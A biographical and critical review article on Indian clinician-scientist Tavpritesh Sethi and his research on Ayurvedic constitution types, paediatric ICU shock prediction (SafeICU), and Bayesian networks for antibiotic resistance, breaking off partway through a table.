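# Tavpritesh Sethi: from medical training to health AI at IIIT Delhi

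## Medical training, doctorate and academic posts

Tavpritesh Sethi is an Indian physician and computational biologist who builds prediction models and other software for hospitals and public health. He is a professor at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi) and the founding head of its Center of Excellence in Healthcare.

Sethi earned his MBBS, India's undergraduate medical degree, at Government Medical College in Amritsar, Punjab. In 2005 he moved to Delhi to do research at the Institute of Genomics and Integrative Biology (IGIB), a laboratory of the government's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). He completed a doctorate there, then spent a year in the paediatrics department of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a large public teaching hospital in the capital, before IIIT Delhi hired him. The dates below come from *Tavpritesh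 Sethi*, his entry in Vidwan, a national directory of Indian researchers, except those for the Stanford visit, which come from his laboratory's website, TavLab, and include the month.

| Period | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2005 – Jun 2013 | Research fellow (PhD 2014) | IGIB |
| Aug 2013 – Jul 2015 | Scientist fellow | IGIB |
| Aug 2015 – Jul 2016 | Research assistant, paediatrics | AIIMS |
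| Aug 2016 – Jan 2021 | Assistant professor, computational biology | IIIT Delhi |
| Feb 2017 – Jan 2019 | Visiting faculty, biomedical informatics | Stanford University |
| Jan 2021 onward | Associate professor, later professor | IIIT Delhi |

Sethi's public profiles differ on two of these lines. IIIT-Delhi's *Tavpritesh Sethi* lists the post before AIIMS as a CSIR "Quick Hire" fellowship at the Fourth Paradigm Institute, a CSIR laboratory for computer modelling in Bengaluru, rather than a post at IGIB. The Vidwan dates leave no gap for another job of any length, so the two entries probably describe the same fellowship. CSIR runs both institutes, and Sethi may have held the post at one and worked at the other. The IGIB version is better supported because only it gives dates.

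The sources also differ on Sethi's rank. Vidwan, the university's main profile and PeerJ's editor page, *Tavpritesh Sethi*, all list Sethi as an associate professor, while the laboratory website says "Professor". The healthcare centre's page, IIIT-Delhi's *Faculty*, has "Professor" under Sethi's name and "Associate Professor" in the paragraph below. An older version of IIIT-Delhi's *Tavpritesh Sethi* matches the laboratory's biography almost word for word, apart from the rank. Someone seems to have updated the rank in some copies but not others, which suggests a promotion after 2021.

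### Ayurvedic body types at the genomics institute

Sethi's first research papers came from an IGIB programme that looked for a biological basis for Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India. Ayurveda sorts people into seven constitution types, or *prakriti*, according to the balance of three principles. Of the three extreme types, *vata* people are thin, quick and dry-skinned, *pitta* people are of medium build and eat and sweat a lot, and *kapha* people are broad and gain weight easily. Ayurvedic texts link each type to particular diseases. If the types corresponded to something measurable, geneticists could use them to group healthy people by disease risk.

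Prasher, Negi and colleagues (2008), in *Whole genome expression and biochemical correlates of extreme constitutional types defined*, looked in blood for biological differences between Ayurvedic constitutional types. Two Ayurvedic physicians screened 850 volunteers and agreed on the type of nearly 80% of those they both assessed in detail. The final group comprised 96 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, half of them women, with 39 classed as *vata*, 29 as *pitta* and 28 as *kapha*. Sethi, one of thirteen authors, helped with the statistics.

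Of 33 routine blood measurements, 15 differed between the types in men and 4 in women, all within the normal range. *Kapha* men had the highest triglycerides and *pitta* men the highest haemoglobin. The team also measured gene activity in samples pooled by type. Of 8,416 annotated genes, 159 differed in activity between types in men and 92 in women.

These results are weaker than they look. Only five genes appear on both the men's and the women's lists, and two random lists of those lengths would share about two. When the team rechecked 18 genes in individual samples with a more exact method, 8 showed the same pattern as in the pooled samples. Body weight is a simpler explanation for the differences in blood fats. Physicians assign the *kapha* label partly because a person is broad and puts on weight, and heavier people tend to have more fat in their blood. The team shuffled the labels at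 random 1,000 times and found smaller differences in the shuffled groups, which is evidence against pure chance. But shuffling cannot separate Ayurvedic type from body build, and the comparison of blood tests did not adjust for weight. Prasher and colleagues called the dataset small and asked for a larger and more varied one.

In 2011 Sethi was first author, with Bhavana Prasher and Mitali Mukerji of IGIB, of an article on "Ayurgenomics", the programme's name for combining Ayurveda and genomics. Tiwari, Kutum and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could sort people into Ayurvedic constitution types as physicians did, in *Recapitulation of Ayurveda constitution types by machine learning of phenotypic traits*. Sethi was the third of fifteen authors, who also included Anurag Agrawal, a lung researcher at IGIB.

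The team worked in 22 villages near Pune, in western India. Field staff screened 10,100 people, and Ayurvedic physicians examined 528 of them closely. Of these, 147 were classed as clear cases of one extreme type (66 *vata*, 46 *kapha*, 35 *pitta*). Each record contained answers to 133 questions on topics such as build, skin, appetite and habits.

In the first test, the program grouped people only by how similar their answers were, without the physicians' labels. It found three groups, which matched the physicians' types for 93.9% of people. Shuffled answers produced no such groups. Among women alone, the program found four groups, two of them close together and both *kapha*.

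For the second test the team trained three kinds of classifier on 90% of the villagers, this time with the labels. With nearly as many questions as people, an ordinary regression would fit noise. One of the three methods, the LASSO, guards against this by choosing the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights),

where λ sets how heavily the method penalises large weights. As λ grows, the weights of uninformative questions shrink to exactly zero and those questions drop out. The LASSO kept 39 of the 133. The elastic net, a variant that tends to keep related questions together, kept 61. A random forest, which takes a vote among thousands of decision trees, used 59.

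All three classifiers labelled the 16 held-out villagers correctly. The team ran a harder test on the 96 north Indians from 2008, for whom it had answers to 106 of the same questions. In that test, the random forest correctly classified every *kapha* person, 97% of the *vata* group and 79% of the *pitta* group.

The program copied the physicians well, but they had assigned the labels using the same questionnaire that the program read. A high score therefore means that the physicians follow consistent rules, but it doesn't show whether the types predict anyone's health. Using only clear cases for the 147 people also helped the score. When Tiwari and colleagues added people of mixed type, most fell between the groups, with some overlap. The original groups therefore look more like parts of a continuum with the middle removed than the "distinct verifiable clusters" described in the paper's abstract.

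### A breath test for asthma, and how to score a test

During the Ayurveda work, IGIB and AIIMS were also running a more conventional study of children with asthma. Sethi worked on it with Rakesh Lodha, the AIIMS paediatrician who later became the main clinical partner in his intensive care research. Inflamed airways give off nitric oxide, which a handheld device can measure in a child's breath in parts per billion (ppb). Doctors already used the reading to follow inflammation over time. The AIIMS team wanted to know whether doctors could also use it to detect an asthma attack.

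*Fractional Exhaled Nitric Oxide in Children with Acute Exacerbation of Asthma* (Raj, Lodha and colleagues, 2013) followed 243 children at the hospital's chest clinic. The children came every three months and whenever their asthma flared up. The team collected 1,183 readings and recorded 174 attacks in 95 children, with a breath reading for 143 of the attacks. Sethi helped gather and analyse the data, Agrawal helped design the study, and IGIB funded it.

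The median reading was 17.7 ppb during an attack and 14.4 ppb at follow-up visits, and the two sets of readings overlapped a great deal. Readings during attacks were well above each child's "personal best", which had a median of 8 ppb. But the personal best was by definition the lowest of several readings, so almost any other reading from that child would tend to be higher.

The team counted a reading of 20 ppb or higher as a sign of an attack. At that cut-off, the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) was 44%, and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged) was 68.7%. If 100 children having an attack and 100 well children took the test, it would detect 44 of the attacks, miss 56, and wrongly flag about 31 of the well children. Flagging 44% of the children at random would detect just as many attacks on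 average, but with 44 false alarms instead of 31.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ppb | 57.3% | 53.5% |
| 16 ppb | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| 20 ppb | 44.0% | 68.7% |
| 25 ppb | 27.3% | 78.7% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve draws this trade-off for every possible cut-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal. The area under the curve, or AUROC, sums up the whole curve in one number. It also has a simple meaning. If X is the reading from a randomly chosen attack and Y a randomly chosen reading from a child who is well, then

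AUROC = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y).

The breath test scored 0.59, meaning it would rank a reading from an attack above a reading without one 59 times in 100. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a test that always ranked the attack higher would score 1.

AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, so it can make a test look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Attacks accounted for 143 of the 1,183 readings. If the other 1,040 all came from children who were well, the 20 ppb cut-off would give 63 correct alarms and about 325 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct, here only one in six, is the test's *precision*. It falls as the condition gets rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

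The test did somewhat better in children whose first reading was under 20 ppb, with an AUROC of 0.64. In those who started at 35 ppb or more, the AUROC was 0.36, worse than chance, though only seven children in that group had a reading from an attack. Nearly all the children were on anti-inflammatory drugs, which lower nitric oxide, and Delhi's polluted air may also have affected the readings. Raj and colleagues concluded that the measurement adds little, and that doctors should diagnose attacks from the child's history, an examination and a lung function test.

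The collaboration continued after the negative result, and in 2017 Sethi, Agrawal, Lodha and others published a study in which they looked for subtypes of asthma in the chemistry of condensed breath.

### The sepsis fellowship, IIIT Delhi and Stanford

Sethi began to raise research money towards the end of his years at IGIB. From 2014 to 2015 he was co-principal investigator on a grant of about 5.2 million rupees from the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum, for a quick way to measure blood pressure. The method used pulse transit time, the time a heartbeat's pressure wave takes to travel along an artery. This time shortens as blood pressure rises. Sujay Deb, an electronics engineer at IIIT Delhi, also won in the same competition, which was for affordable blood pressure devices. The two may have shared the project, which would make it an early link to Sethi's future employer.

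In 2014 Sethi won a larger award, an early career fellowship from the India Alliance, which shaped his work for the next decade. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the Indian government's Department of Biotechnology jointly fund the alliance. The project (grant IA/CPHE/14/1/501504) aimed to detect sepsis early in children's intensive care units. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment gives the best chance of stopping it. Sethi proposed to combine doctors' clinical records with "big data", and the work at AIIMS led to SafeICU, a database of monitoring and treatment records from the hospital's paediatric unit.

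IRINS's *Dr Tavpritesh Sethi*, a second copy of the Vidwan record, lists the grant as 19,456,800 rupees, starting in 2015. India Alliance (2015) gave the scheme's terms in its January newsletter. Early career fellowships lasted five years, so Sethi's would have ended around 2020 unless the funder extended it, although the IRINS entry still lists it as ongoing. Researchers could apply from one year before completing their doctorate to four years after. The budget was capped at 17 million rupees, less than Sethi received. The allowance for working elsewhere, listed separately in the table of terms, may account for the difference.

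The AIIMS paediatrics department hosted the fellowship, according to *Dr. Tavpritesh Sethi*, a conference biography that describes him as a clinician "turned computational scientist". So his year on the AIIMS staff, from August 2015, coincided with the early part of the fellowship. In August 2016 Sethi became an assistant professor at IIIT Delhi and kept the fellowship at AIIMS. Six months later he went to Stanford's medical school as visiting faculty in biomedical informatics, the study of how to store and use medical data.

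For two years, Sethi held a university post in Delhi, a fellowship at a hospital across the city and a visiting position at Stanford in California. India Alliance early career fellows could spend up to two years outside the host institute, on 3,000 dollars a month. The Stanford visit lasted exactly 24 months, so it was very probably the time away that the fellowship allowed.

The visit led to "Pharmacovigilance Using Textual Data", a two-page note that Sethi wrote with Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of biomedical informatics, and published in the journal *Drug Safety* in 2017. Pharmacovigilance means monitoring drugs already in use for harmful effects, and some of the evidence is in free text such as doctors' notes. Sethi and Shah called for a closer and broader reading of such text and its context. Context matters because the word "rash" in a doctor's note may record a side effect, the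 reason for the prescription, or a symptom the patient denied having. Sethi also worked with Stanford colleagues on wiseR, a program for building Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link variables by probability.

### Roles at IIIT Delhi and honours

Sethi's main post is in the computational biology department, where he teaches human physiology, statistics, network analysis and machine learning for medicine. The faculty page of the Center of Excellence in Healthcare lists Sethi and eleven others, five of them from computational biology and most of the rest from electronics and computer science. They include Deb and Pushpendra Singh, whose team wrote the software for Delhi's helpline for women in distress. According to Ashoka University's profile, *Tavpritesh Sethi*, he also has a role in IIIT Delhi's Infosys Centre for AI and leads the university's entrepreneurship work.

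The earliest personal honour in Sethi's Vidwan record is a place on the Indian edition of *MIT Technology Review*'s Innovators Under 35, or TR35, in 2013. According to *About the MIT Technology Review Under 35 Award* (2023), a page from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the magazine started the global list in 1999 and added regional ones from 2010. Regional winners are automatically considered for the global list, so a place on the Indian list ranks below a place on the global one. The Indian list could also have fewer than 35 winners, as in the year covered by Asian Scientist's *MIT Technological Review's Top 18 Indian Innovators Under 35* (2011). Sethi's profiles list the prize but not the project it recognised. The award came at the end of his doctoral work at IGIB, before the sepsis fellowship.

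Sethi became a Kavli Fellow in 2015 through the US National Academy of Sciences' Kavli Frontiers of Science symposia for young researchers. The Royal Society gave him a Diversity Travel Award in 2016. His university profile also lists him as a fellow of Sigma Xi, an international honour society for scientists. He has edited for several journals, including *PLOS One* and *Scientific Reports*, and sits on the scientific advisory committees of two Indian Council of Medical Research institutes, one for epidemiology and one for occupational health.

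## Predicting shock in children's intensive care at AIIMS

For his sepsis fellowship, Sethi needed a detailed record of how vital signs change in sick children before their condition worsens. From 2015 he and Rakesh Lodha built a database, SafeICU (Sepsis Advanced Forecasting Engine), in the eight-bed paediatric intensive care unit at AIIMS. Jhuma Sankar, another AIIMS paediatrician, later helped lead the research.

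The bedside monitors send their readings to a central station, and the team wrote software to copy them to its own servers. SafeICU records each child's heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day. It also holds laboratory results, treatment charts, doctors' and nurses' notes, and the outcome of each stay.

The published figures for the dataset's size are inconsistent. In 2017 the team reported over 60,000 hours of monitoring. *Predicting Hemodynamic Shock from Thermal Images using Machine Learning* (Nagori, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) gave more than 300,000 patient-hours, and *Early Prediction of Hemodynamic Shock in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (Vats, Nagori and colleagues, 2022) gave 1.5 million. Eight beds, even if always full, produce only about 70,000 patient-hours a year, so 1.5 million would take more than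 two decades. The 1.5 million may be a sum of hours counted separately for each vital sign. The number of children is a safer measure, and TavLab puts it at more than 2,500 between 2015 and 2025.

In April 2026, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues announced the database's public release in *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*. Researchers must apply for access and sign a data use agreement. The team removed names, replaced patient numbers with codes and shifted each child's dates by a random amount, which preserves the intervals between events.

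Open records of this kind are rare for children. Paediatric units are often small, and the one at AIIMS took a decade to reach 2,500 patients. Many hospitals, especially in poorer countries, chart vital signs only now and then. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* that national registries cover more children but lack the time-stamped readings that prediction models need. Their review covers the main open alternative, a Chinese hospital's records of about 12,900 children. That database is larger than SafeICU, but the hospital's staff charted vital signs at irregular intervals. Of the children in it, 9.2% died, well above the 2–4% usual in Britain and the United States, so models trained on it may not work in those countries.

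Researchers have therefore often trained models on data from adults. This is risky because normal values change with age. For example, a heart rate of 150 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a teenager.

### Cold feet in a thermal picture

Shock is a failure of blood circulation that deprives the organs of oxygen. Doctors can often reverse it if they act early. In many children with shock, the body narrows the blood vessels in the skin and limbs to protect the vital organs. The feet cool while the abdomen stays warm, and a thermal camera can measure the difference without touching the child.

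To train a model, the team first needed to label each child as in shock or not. They used the shock index:

shock index = heart rate ÷ systolic blood pressure

Systolic pressure is the peak pressure at each heartbeat. In shock the heart speeds up and the pressure tends to fall, so the index rises. In Devadiga and colleagues' study, the cut-off falls with age, from 2.3 for babies up to three months old to 0.77 for children over 12. A four-year-old with a heart rate of 130 and a systolic pressure of 100 has an index of 1.3, above the cut-off of 1.15 for that age. The same index in a five-month-old is well below the cut-off of 1.7. The index is only a stand-in for a doctor's diagnosis, since fever, pain or crying can also raise the heart rate.

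Nagori and colleagues took 539 thermal images in 2016 and 2017 with a cheap camera attached to an Android phone. They analysed the 253 images, from 51 children, for which a catheter in an artery gave a continuous blood pressure reading. The method had four steps:

1. Software converted each image to greyscale and described its shapes by the direction of their edges.
2. Two random forests, one for the abdomen and one for the feet, picked out those regions.
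3. The software took the median brightness of each region and calculated the gap as a percentage: (abdomen − foot) ÷ abdomen × 100.
4. A regression combined this gap with the child's pulse rate and age to give the odds of shock.

The regression had the form

log odds of shock = a + b₁ × gap + b₂ × pulse rate + b₃ × age + u,

where u is an adjustment for the individual child. It is needed because the team photographed each child about five times. The average brightness values give a gap of about 16% in the shock images and 12% in the others.

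The team repeated the test ten times, each time training on 70% of the data and keeping every child's images on one side of the split. The average results were:

| Time after the image | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.75 | 58% | 74% |
| 3 hours | 0.77 | 65% | 75% |
| 6 hours | 0.68 | 58% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 0.69 | 62% | 72% |

These scores are moderate, and it isn't clear how much the camera contributed. Pulse rate is almost the same as heart rate, which is the numerator of the shock index, so the model's inputs included part of what it was predicting. Pulse rate also differed between the two groups far more clearly than the thermal gap did. The main results don't include a score for pulse rate and age without the image, which would have shown how much the image added.

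The forecasts are also easier than they sound. The number of shock images barely changed between hour 0 and hour 3 (84 and 86), so the team evidently included children who were already in shock when it took the image. For them, the model only had to predict that shock would continue.

Nagori and colleagues hoped that community health workers could one day use the camera in villages. Precision would fall sharply there because shock would be rarer than in the study, where over 40% of the images showed a child in shock. If 5 children in 100 were in shock and the three-hour model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 16% of its alarms would be right, instead of 75%. The model also missed at least a third of shock cases at every time point, and the team warned doctors not to withhold treatment because of a negative result.

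### From single images to video

Vats and colleagues filmed children for several minutes at a time because a single image can mislead if the child has just moved or kicked off a blanket. One neural network discarded frames in which a blanket covered the child. A second masked nurses and doctors who had stepped into view, and a third outlined the abdomen and feet pixel by pixel. The team then fed the temperature gap and heart rate, second by second, into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes sequences. This preprocessing clearly helped, since the best AUROC for detecting shock was 0.60 when the team instead let a network learn from the raw images.

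The study covered 406 videos of 22 children. Vats and colleagues' headline result was their highest AUROC, 0.81, for predicting shock five hours ahead. The scores for zero to six hours ahead were 0.78, 0.76, 0.69, 0.74, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.73. There is no obvious medical reason why shock should be easier to predict five hours ahead than two. The peak is probably luck, and the highest of seven noisy scores usually overstates how well a model performs.

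The noise comes from the small number of children. Videos of the same child resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than a video of a new child would. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of videos, m the average number per child and ρ how alike one child's videos are, from 0 (no more than strangers') to 1 (identical). Here n is 406 and m is about 18. If ρ were 0.5, the 406 videos would carry as much information as about 42 independent ones. If it were 1, they would be worth 22, the number of children.

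Vats and colleagues rightly kept each child's videos together when they divided the data, but this left only four or five children in each test group. The standard error on the 0.81 was 0.06, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.69 to 0.93 that includes all seven scores.

The method detects "cold shock", the form common in babies and young children. But in "warm shock", the blood vessels in the skin widen and the feet stay warm, so the temperature gap would give little warning.

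### A shock model for other hospitals

Models often do worse in a new hospital, where patients, equipment and care practices differ. External validation checks for this by testing a model on patients from a hospital whose data was not used to train it. Sethi's group tested shock models this way, using models that relied on monitor readings instead of a camera.

Nagori, Kalia and colleagues posted the first attempt, *Generalized Prediction of Shock in Intensive Care Units using Deep Learning*, in January 2021. They used data from SafeICU and from MIMIC, a database of adult patients from one Boston hospital. The AUROC fell from 0.78 on the Boston data to 0.66 in New Delhi (95% interval 0.54 to 0.78), and at the low end of that interval the model would be little better than guessing.

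Five months later the group replaced the preprint with a new version, *Generalized Prediction of Hemodynamic Shock in Intensive Care Units* (Nagori, Singh and colleagues, 2021). The AUROC was now nearly the same on US data (0.86) and in New Delhi (0.87).

The clearest change was in the training data, which came from eICU, a collection of records from hospitals across the United States, 156 of which met the study's criteria. The team split the data by hospital, so that each test used hospitals the model had not seen. A model trained in one hospital can learn practices particular to it, so training across many makes the model rely on patterns that most of them share. MIMIC became a second external test, on which the model had an AUROC of 0.87.

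The inputs and the task seem to have changed too. The second version's abstract emphasizes vital signs that monitors record in real time, while the first describes a "fractal deep-learning approach" without listing inputs. Neither abstract defines shock. A later model, SIgnose, used the same three databases and got nearly identical scores. It predicted an abnormal shock index up to eight hours ahead, and the second 2021 model probably did too. The score on US data also rose, by 0.08, so better transfer between hospitals can't explain the whole improvement, and some of it came from a better model, an easier task, or both.

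The task may have been fairly easy, for two reasons. The inputs include heart rate and blood pressure, and the shock index is heart rate divided by blood pressure. A child whose index is already close to the cut-off is also more likely to cross it, and a nurse could calculate the current index by hand. A fair test would compare the model with a simple rule based on that index, but the SIgnose abstract doesn't include this comparison.

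The other reason is the mix of patients. Besides AUROC, the group reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. The New Delhi AUPRC was 0.91, higher than the AUROC, which suggests that shock made up more than half the test cases. If so, an alarm that always sounded would be right more than half the time.

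*Prospective validation* means testing a finished model on data collected after it was built. *Development and Prospective Validation of Predictive Model for Early Hemodynamic Deterioration* (2026), the preprint on SIgnose, includes such a test on 88 patients in the paediatric unit. The AUROC was 0.885, slightly higher than on the older SafeICU data, which is the best evidence so far that the shock model remains accurate over time. But the 95% interval, 0.868 to 0.902, is too narrow. It would be about four times as wide with one observation per child, so it was very probably calculated as if many stretches of monitoring from the same child were independent.

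SIgnose used 3,970 measures of how vital signs vary and trend over time. These transferred between hospitals better than deep learning or features from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model.

Devadiga and colleagues studied a different obstacle, which is that a model trained on readings taken every few minutes may fail in a hospital where nurses record them once an hour. The team turned each vital sign into a sequence of symbols, hid 15% of them and trained a network to predict the hidden ones, much as language models learn from text with missing words. They then used what the network had learned from five-minute data to predict shock eight hours ahead. The AUROC was 0.87 with five-minute readings and between 0.78 and 0.88 when the team reduced the test data to one reading every 10 to 60 minutes.

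The result is useful for hospitals with little equipment, but the thinned data were still medians of continuous readings from a monitor. A nurse's hourly note is a single reading and may be late or missing. The test also left out patients without a catheter in an artery, and hospitals that chart by hand probably have few patients with one.

### Hypothermia and false alarms

The group also built a model called ThermoGnose to predict hypothermia, a body temperature below 35°C. Pradeep Singh and colleagues trained it on data from 193 stays in the unit by 148 children. For each stretch of about four hours, the software calculated thousands of measures from the vital signs and kept the 726 most informative. It passed these to a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team then ran the finished model on new patients.

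TavLab gives the results in the paper's abstract, and the false alarms in the last column follow from the precision:

| Test | Warning time | AUROC | Precision | False alarms per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 30 minutes | 0.85 | 59.2% | 41 |
| Original data | 4 hours | 0.77 | 41.3% | 59 |
| New patients | 30 minutes | 0.80 | 53% | 47 |
| New patients | 30 minutes to 4 hours | 0.70 | 38.5% | 61 |

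Both scores at 30 minutes were lower in the prospective test, and none of the reported figures is superior, although the abstract describes the results as "equal and superior". The drop in precision is within the normal spread of the original tests (a standard deviation of 8.8 points), so "equal" is defensible for precision. But the AUROC fell by 5.2 points, more than three times its standard deviation of 1.6.

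A modest drop is normal when a model is tested on new patients, and the results are still respectable. About one false alarm for each correct one might be acceptable if staff respond by checking a child's temperature or fetching a blanket. With the longer warning time, there would be about three false alarms for every two correct ones. The abstract doesn't give the model's sensitivity, so readers can't tell how many cases of hypothermia it missed.

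### Has any of this changed care?

At a conference in Washington in September 2019, Sethi said that a new machine-learning article appeared every 20 minutes but that only a small fraction affected bedside care, according to the meeting report *Recent Advances in Systems and Network Medicine* (Kurnat-Thoma, Baranova and colleagues, 2020). He presented SafeICU as part of his group's effort to close that gap.

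By that standard, the prediction models have not yet succeeded. No published result for shock or hypothermia shows that doctors treated a child differently because of an alarm, or that children did better. The prospective tests measured only whether the predictions were right, which is a necessary step. Devadiga and colleagues write that only further prospective studies can show whether their approach improves patients' outcomes.

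Other work from the collaboration is closer to daily practice. The group installed a dashboard on antibiotic resistance in the same unit. With Sankar and Lodha, it developed ContraIndicator, which uses language processing to detect possible harmful interactions between drugs prescribed in paediatric intensive care. TavLab lists the ContraIndicator paper but gives no results. Sethi and Lodha also took part in a study of oxygen treatment for premature babies, which used no prediction model and tested whether a written policy would help nurses keep oxygen levels in the target range.

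The wider field had the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (Choudhury and Urena, 2022) found that few if any AI systems for newborn and paediatric intensive care had been used in real units and followed over time. Newer models are more accurate, but the evidence for them is still mostly retrospective. The strongest comparison is with PicEWS, a model from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* (Stein, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the records of 1,167 children. The model predicted 90% of deteriorations that occurred within the next 12 hours, with fewer than two false alarms for each correct one, and had an AUROC of 0.949.

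PicEWS and the SafeICU models predict different things, so PicEWS's higher AUROC doesn't prove that it is better. But its target is closer to what doctors care about: a child needing more drugs to support the heart, a rising level of lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), a move to an artificial heart and lung machine, or death. Stein and colleagues also compared PicEWS with an organ failure score that doctors already use, and that score gave more than ten false alarms for each correct one. Sethi's group has the advantage in validation, because SIgnose has had both an external and a prospective test and PicEWS has had neither.

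SIgnose also compares well with the ten studies of the Chinese database that Ganatra and colleagues reviewed, only one of which tested a model across different patient populations. The reviewers argue that a good AUROC is not enough for use on a ward. Doctors also need to know whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 30 in 100 children given a 30% risk go on to deteriorate, and they need evidence that acting on its alarms would do more good than harm. The SIgnose abstract doesn't report calibration or provide that evidence.

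## Tracking antibiotic resistance, from one ward to a national network

A doctor treating a child for suspected sepsis has to choose an antibiotic before knowing which drugs will work. Growing bacteria from a sample, such as blood, and testing different drugs on them usually takes two or three days. Antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, makes the first choice more likely to fail. Sethi's group has looked for patterns in these routine test results that could improve the choice, first in the children's unit at AIIMS and then across India.

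In *Bayesian Network Informed Antimicrobial Stewardship in the SAFE-ICU Initiative*, Sethi, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018) used the records in SafeICU. Doctors had ordered tests on 4,577 samples, and 552 of them grew an organism. Bacteria that resist one drug often resist related drugs. The team wanted one model of all the drugs and species together, so that a doctor could enter the known results and see the odds for the remaining drugs.

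### How a Bayesian network works

The team chose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. Take an invented example with 100 infections and two related drugs:

| | Resists ceftazidime | Responds to ceftazidime |
|---|---|---|
| Resists cefotaxime | 54 | 6 |
| Responds to cefotaxime | 8 | 32 |

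Before any test, the chance that an infection resists ceftazidime is 62%. If the laboratory finds resistance to cefotaxime, the chance rises to 54 in 60, or 90%. If cefotaxime works, the chance falls to 8 in 40, or 20%. A network with an arrow from cefotaxime to ceftazidime stores the 90% and the 20%, along with the 60% chance of cefotaxime resistance. The network can also estimate cefotaxime resistance from a ceftazidime result. An infection that resists ceftazidime has an 87% chance (54 in 62) of resisting cefotaxime.

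For two drugs the table is enough. Fifteen drugs have 32,768 possible combinations of results, far more than the 552 positive cultures could fill. A Bayesian network gets round this by assuming that each variable depends directly on only a few others:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The software found the arrows by "hill climbing". At each step, this method adds, removes or reverses whichever single arrow most improves a score, and it stops when no change helps. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra complexity.

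With so few cultures, a handful of unusual ones could add or remove an arrow. The team therefore repeated the search on 500 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original cultures, with some cultures appearing more than once and others not at all. For example, if 450 of the 500 resulting networks link cefotaxime and ceftazidime, the link has a strength of 0.9. If only 270 of those 450 arrows point from cefotaxime to ceftazidime, the link is stable but its direction is doubtful.

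### The case for testing chloramphenicol

In the AIIMS network, arrows led from cefotaxime to several other drugs. When the team entered resistance to cefotaxime, ceftazidime and amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, the drug most likely to work was chloramphenicol, with a probability of 60%. Chloramphenicol is an old antibiotic that attacks bacteria differently from those three, and the laboratory had tested only 11% of the cultures against it. In a longer paper on three years of the unit's records, the group suggested that more chloramphenicol testing might reduce overuse of ertapenem, a carbapenem. Doctors try to save carbapenems for infections that resist most other drugs.

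The 60% comes from very little data. Eleven per cent of 552 is about 61 cultures, and even if all of them had resisted the other three drugs, the 95% range would be roughly 48% to 72%. The laboratory may also have picked cultures in which it expected chloramphenicol to work, and if so, the drug would work less often in the rest. Sethi and colleagues acknowledged that doctors may avoid it because of its side effects, which in rare cases include fatal bone marrow failure. Their suggestion of more testing is still sensible because it would show whether the 60% is right.

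### Why an arrow is not a cause

The data in the two-drug example fit an arrow in either direction equally well. A network with the arrow from ceftazidime to cefotaxime, and probabilities of 62%, 87% and 16%, reproduces the same table. With more variables, the software can sometimes work out a direction, but a cause missing from the data can still make that direction wrong. In *wiseR*, Maheshwari, Pahwa and Sethi (2021) give the example of children's shoe size and IQ, which rise together only because both depend on age. Similarly, a long earlier hospital stay elsewhere could have exposed a child to bacteria that resist both drugs. Resampling doesn't solve this, because the missing cause affects every resample.

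How much this matters depends on the decision. A doctor choosing a drug for one child only needs to know that bacteria resistant to cefotaxime are probably also resistant to ceftazidime, whatever the reason. A hospital that restricts cefotaxime, hoping to reduce resistance to ceftazidime, needs the arrow between them to show cause and effect. Maheshwari and colleagues call these two uses "seeing" and "doing".

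Sethi and Maheshwari (2018) describe wiseR, a free package they released for the statistical language R. The group used it for the AIIMS study and later for national data. Doctors can use it to build a network without writing code, forbid impossible arrows, and publish the result as a dashboard. TavLab's *Antibiotic Steward* is a public web application of this type, with networks for six kinds of bacteria.

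wiseR can also recommend actions. The user gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the program looks for the choices with the highest average value. This is "doing", so the advice is only as good as the causal arrows behind it. Maheshwari and colleagues don't always keep to their own distinction. They describe a link between a blood protein, S100A12, and severe COVID-19 as "causality", although the data came from observing patients and severe illness could itself raise the protein. They also kept any link that appeared in just over half of 51 resampled networks, which is a low bar.

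### Resistance in 21 hospitals

The ICMR set up its resistance surveillance network in 2013. The network began collecting data at four centres and grew to 21 large referral hospitals, which test bacteria using the same procedure. *Emerging trends in antimicrobial resistance in bloodstream infections* (Kaur, Singh and Sethi, 2024) analysed 81,265 blood samples that the hospitals collected from 2017 to 2022. Jasmine Kaur worked at both IIIT Delhi and the ICMR, and Harpreet Singh is in the ICMR's biomedical informatics division.

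The team fitted a straight line to the monthly resistance rates, allowing for differences between hospitals. The last column of this table multiplies the monthly change by 72 months:

| Bacteria | Drug | Average resistance | Change per month (points) | Change over six years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
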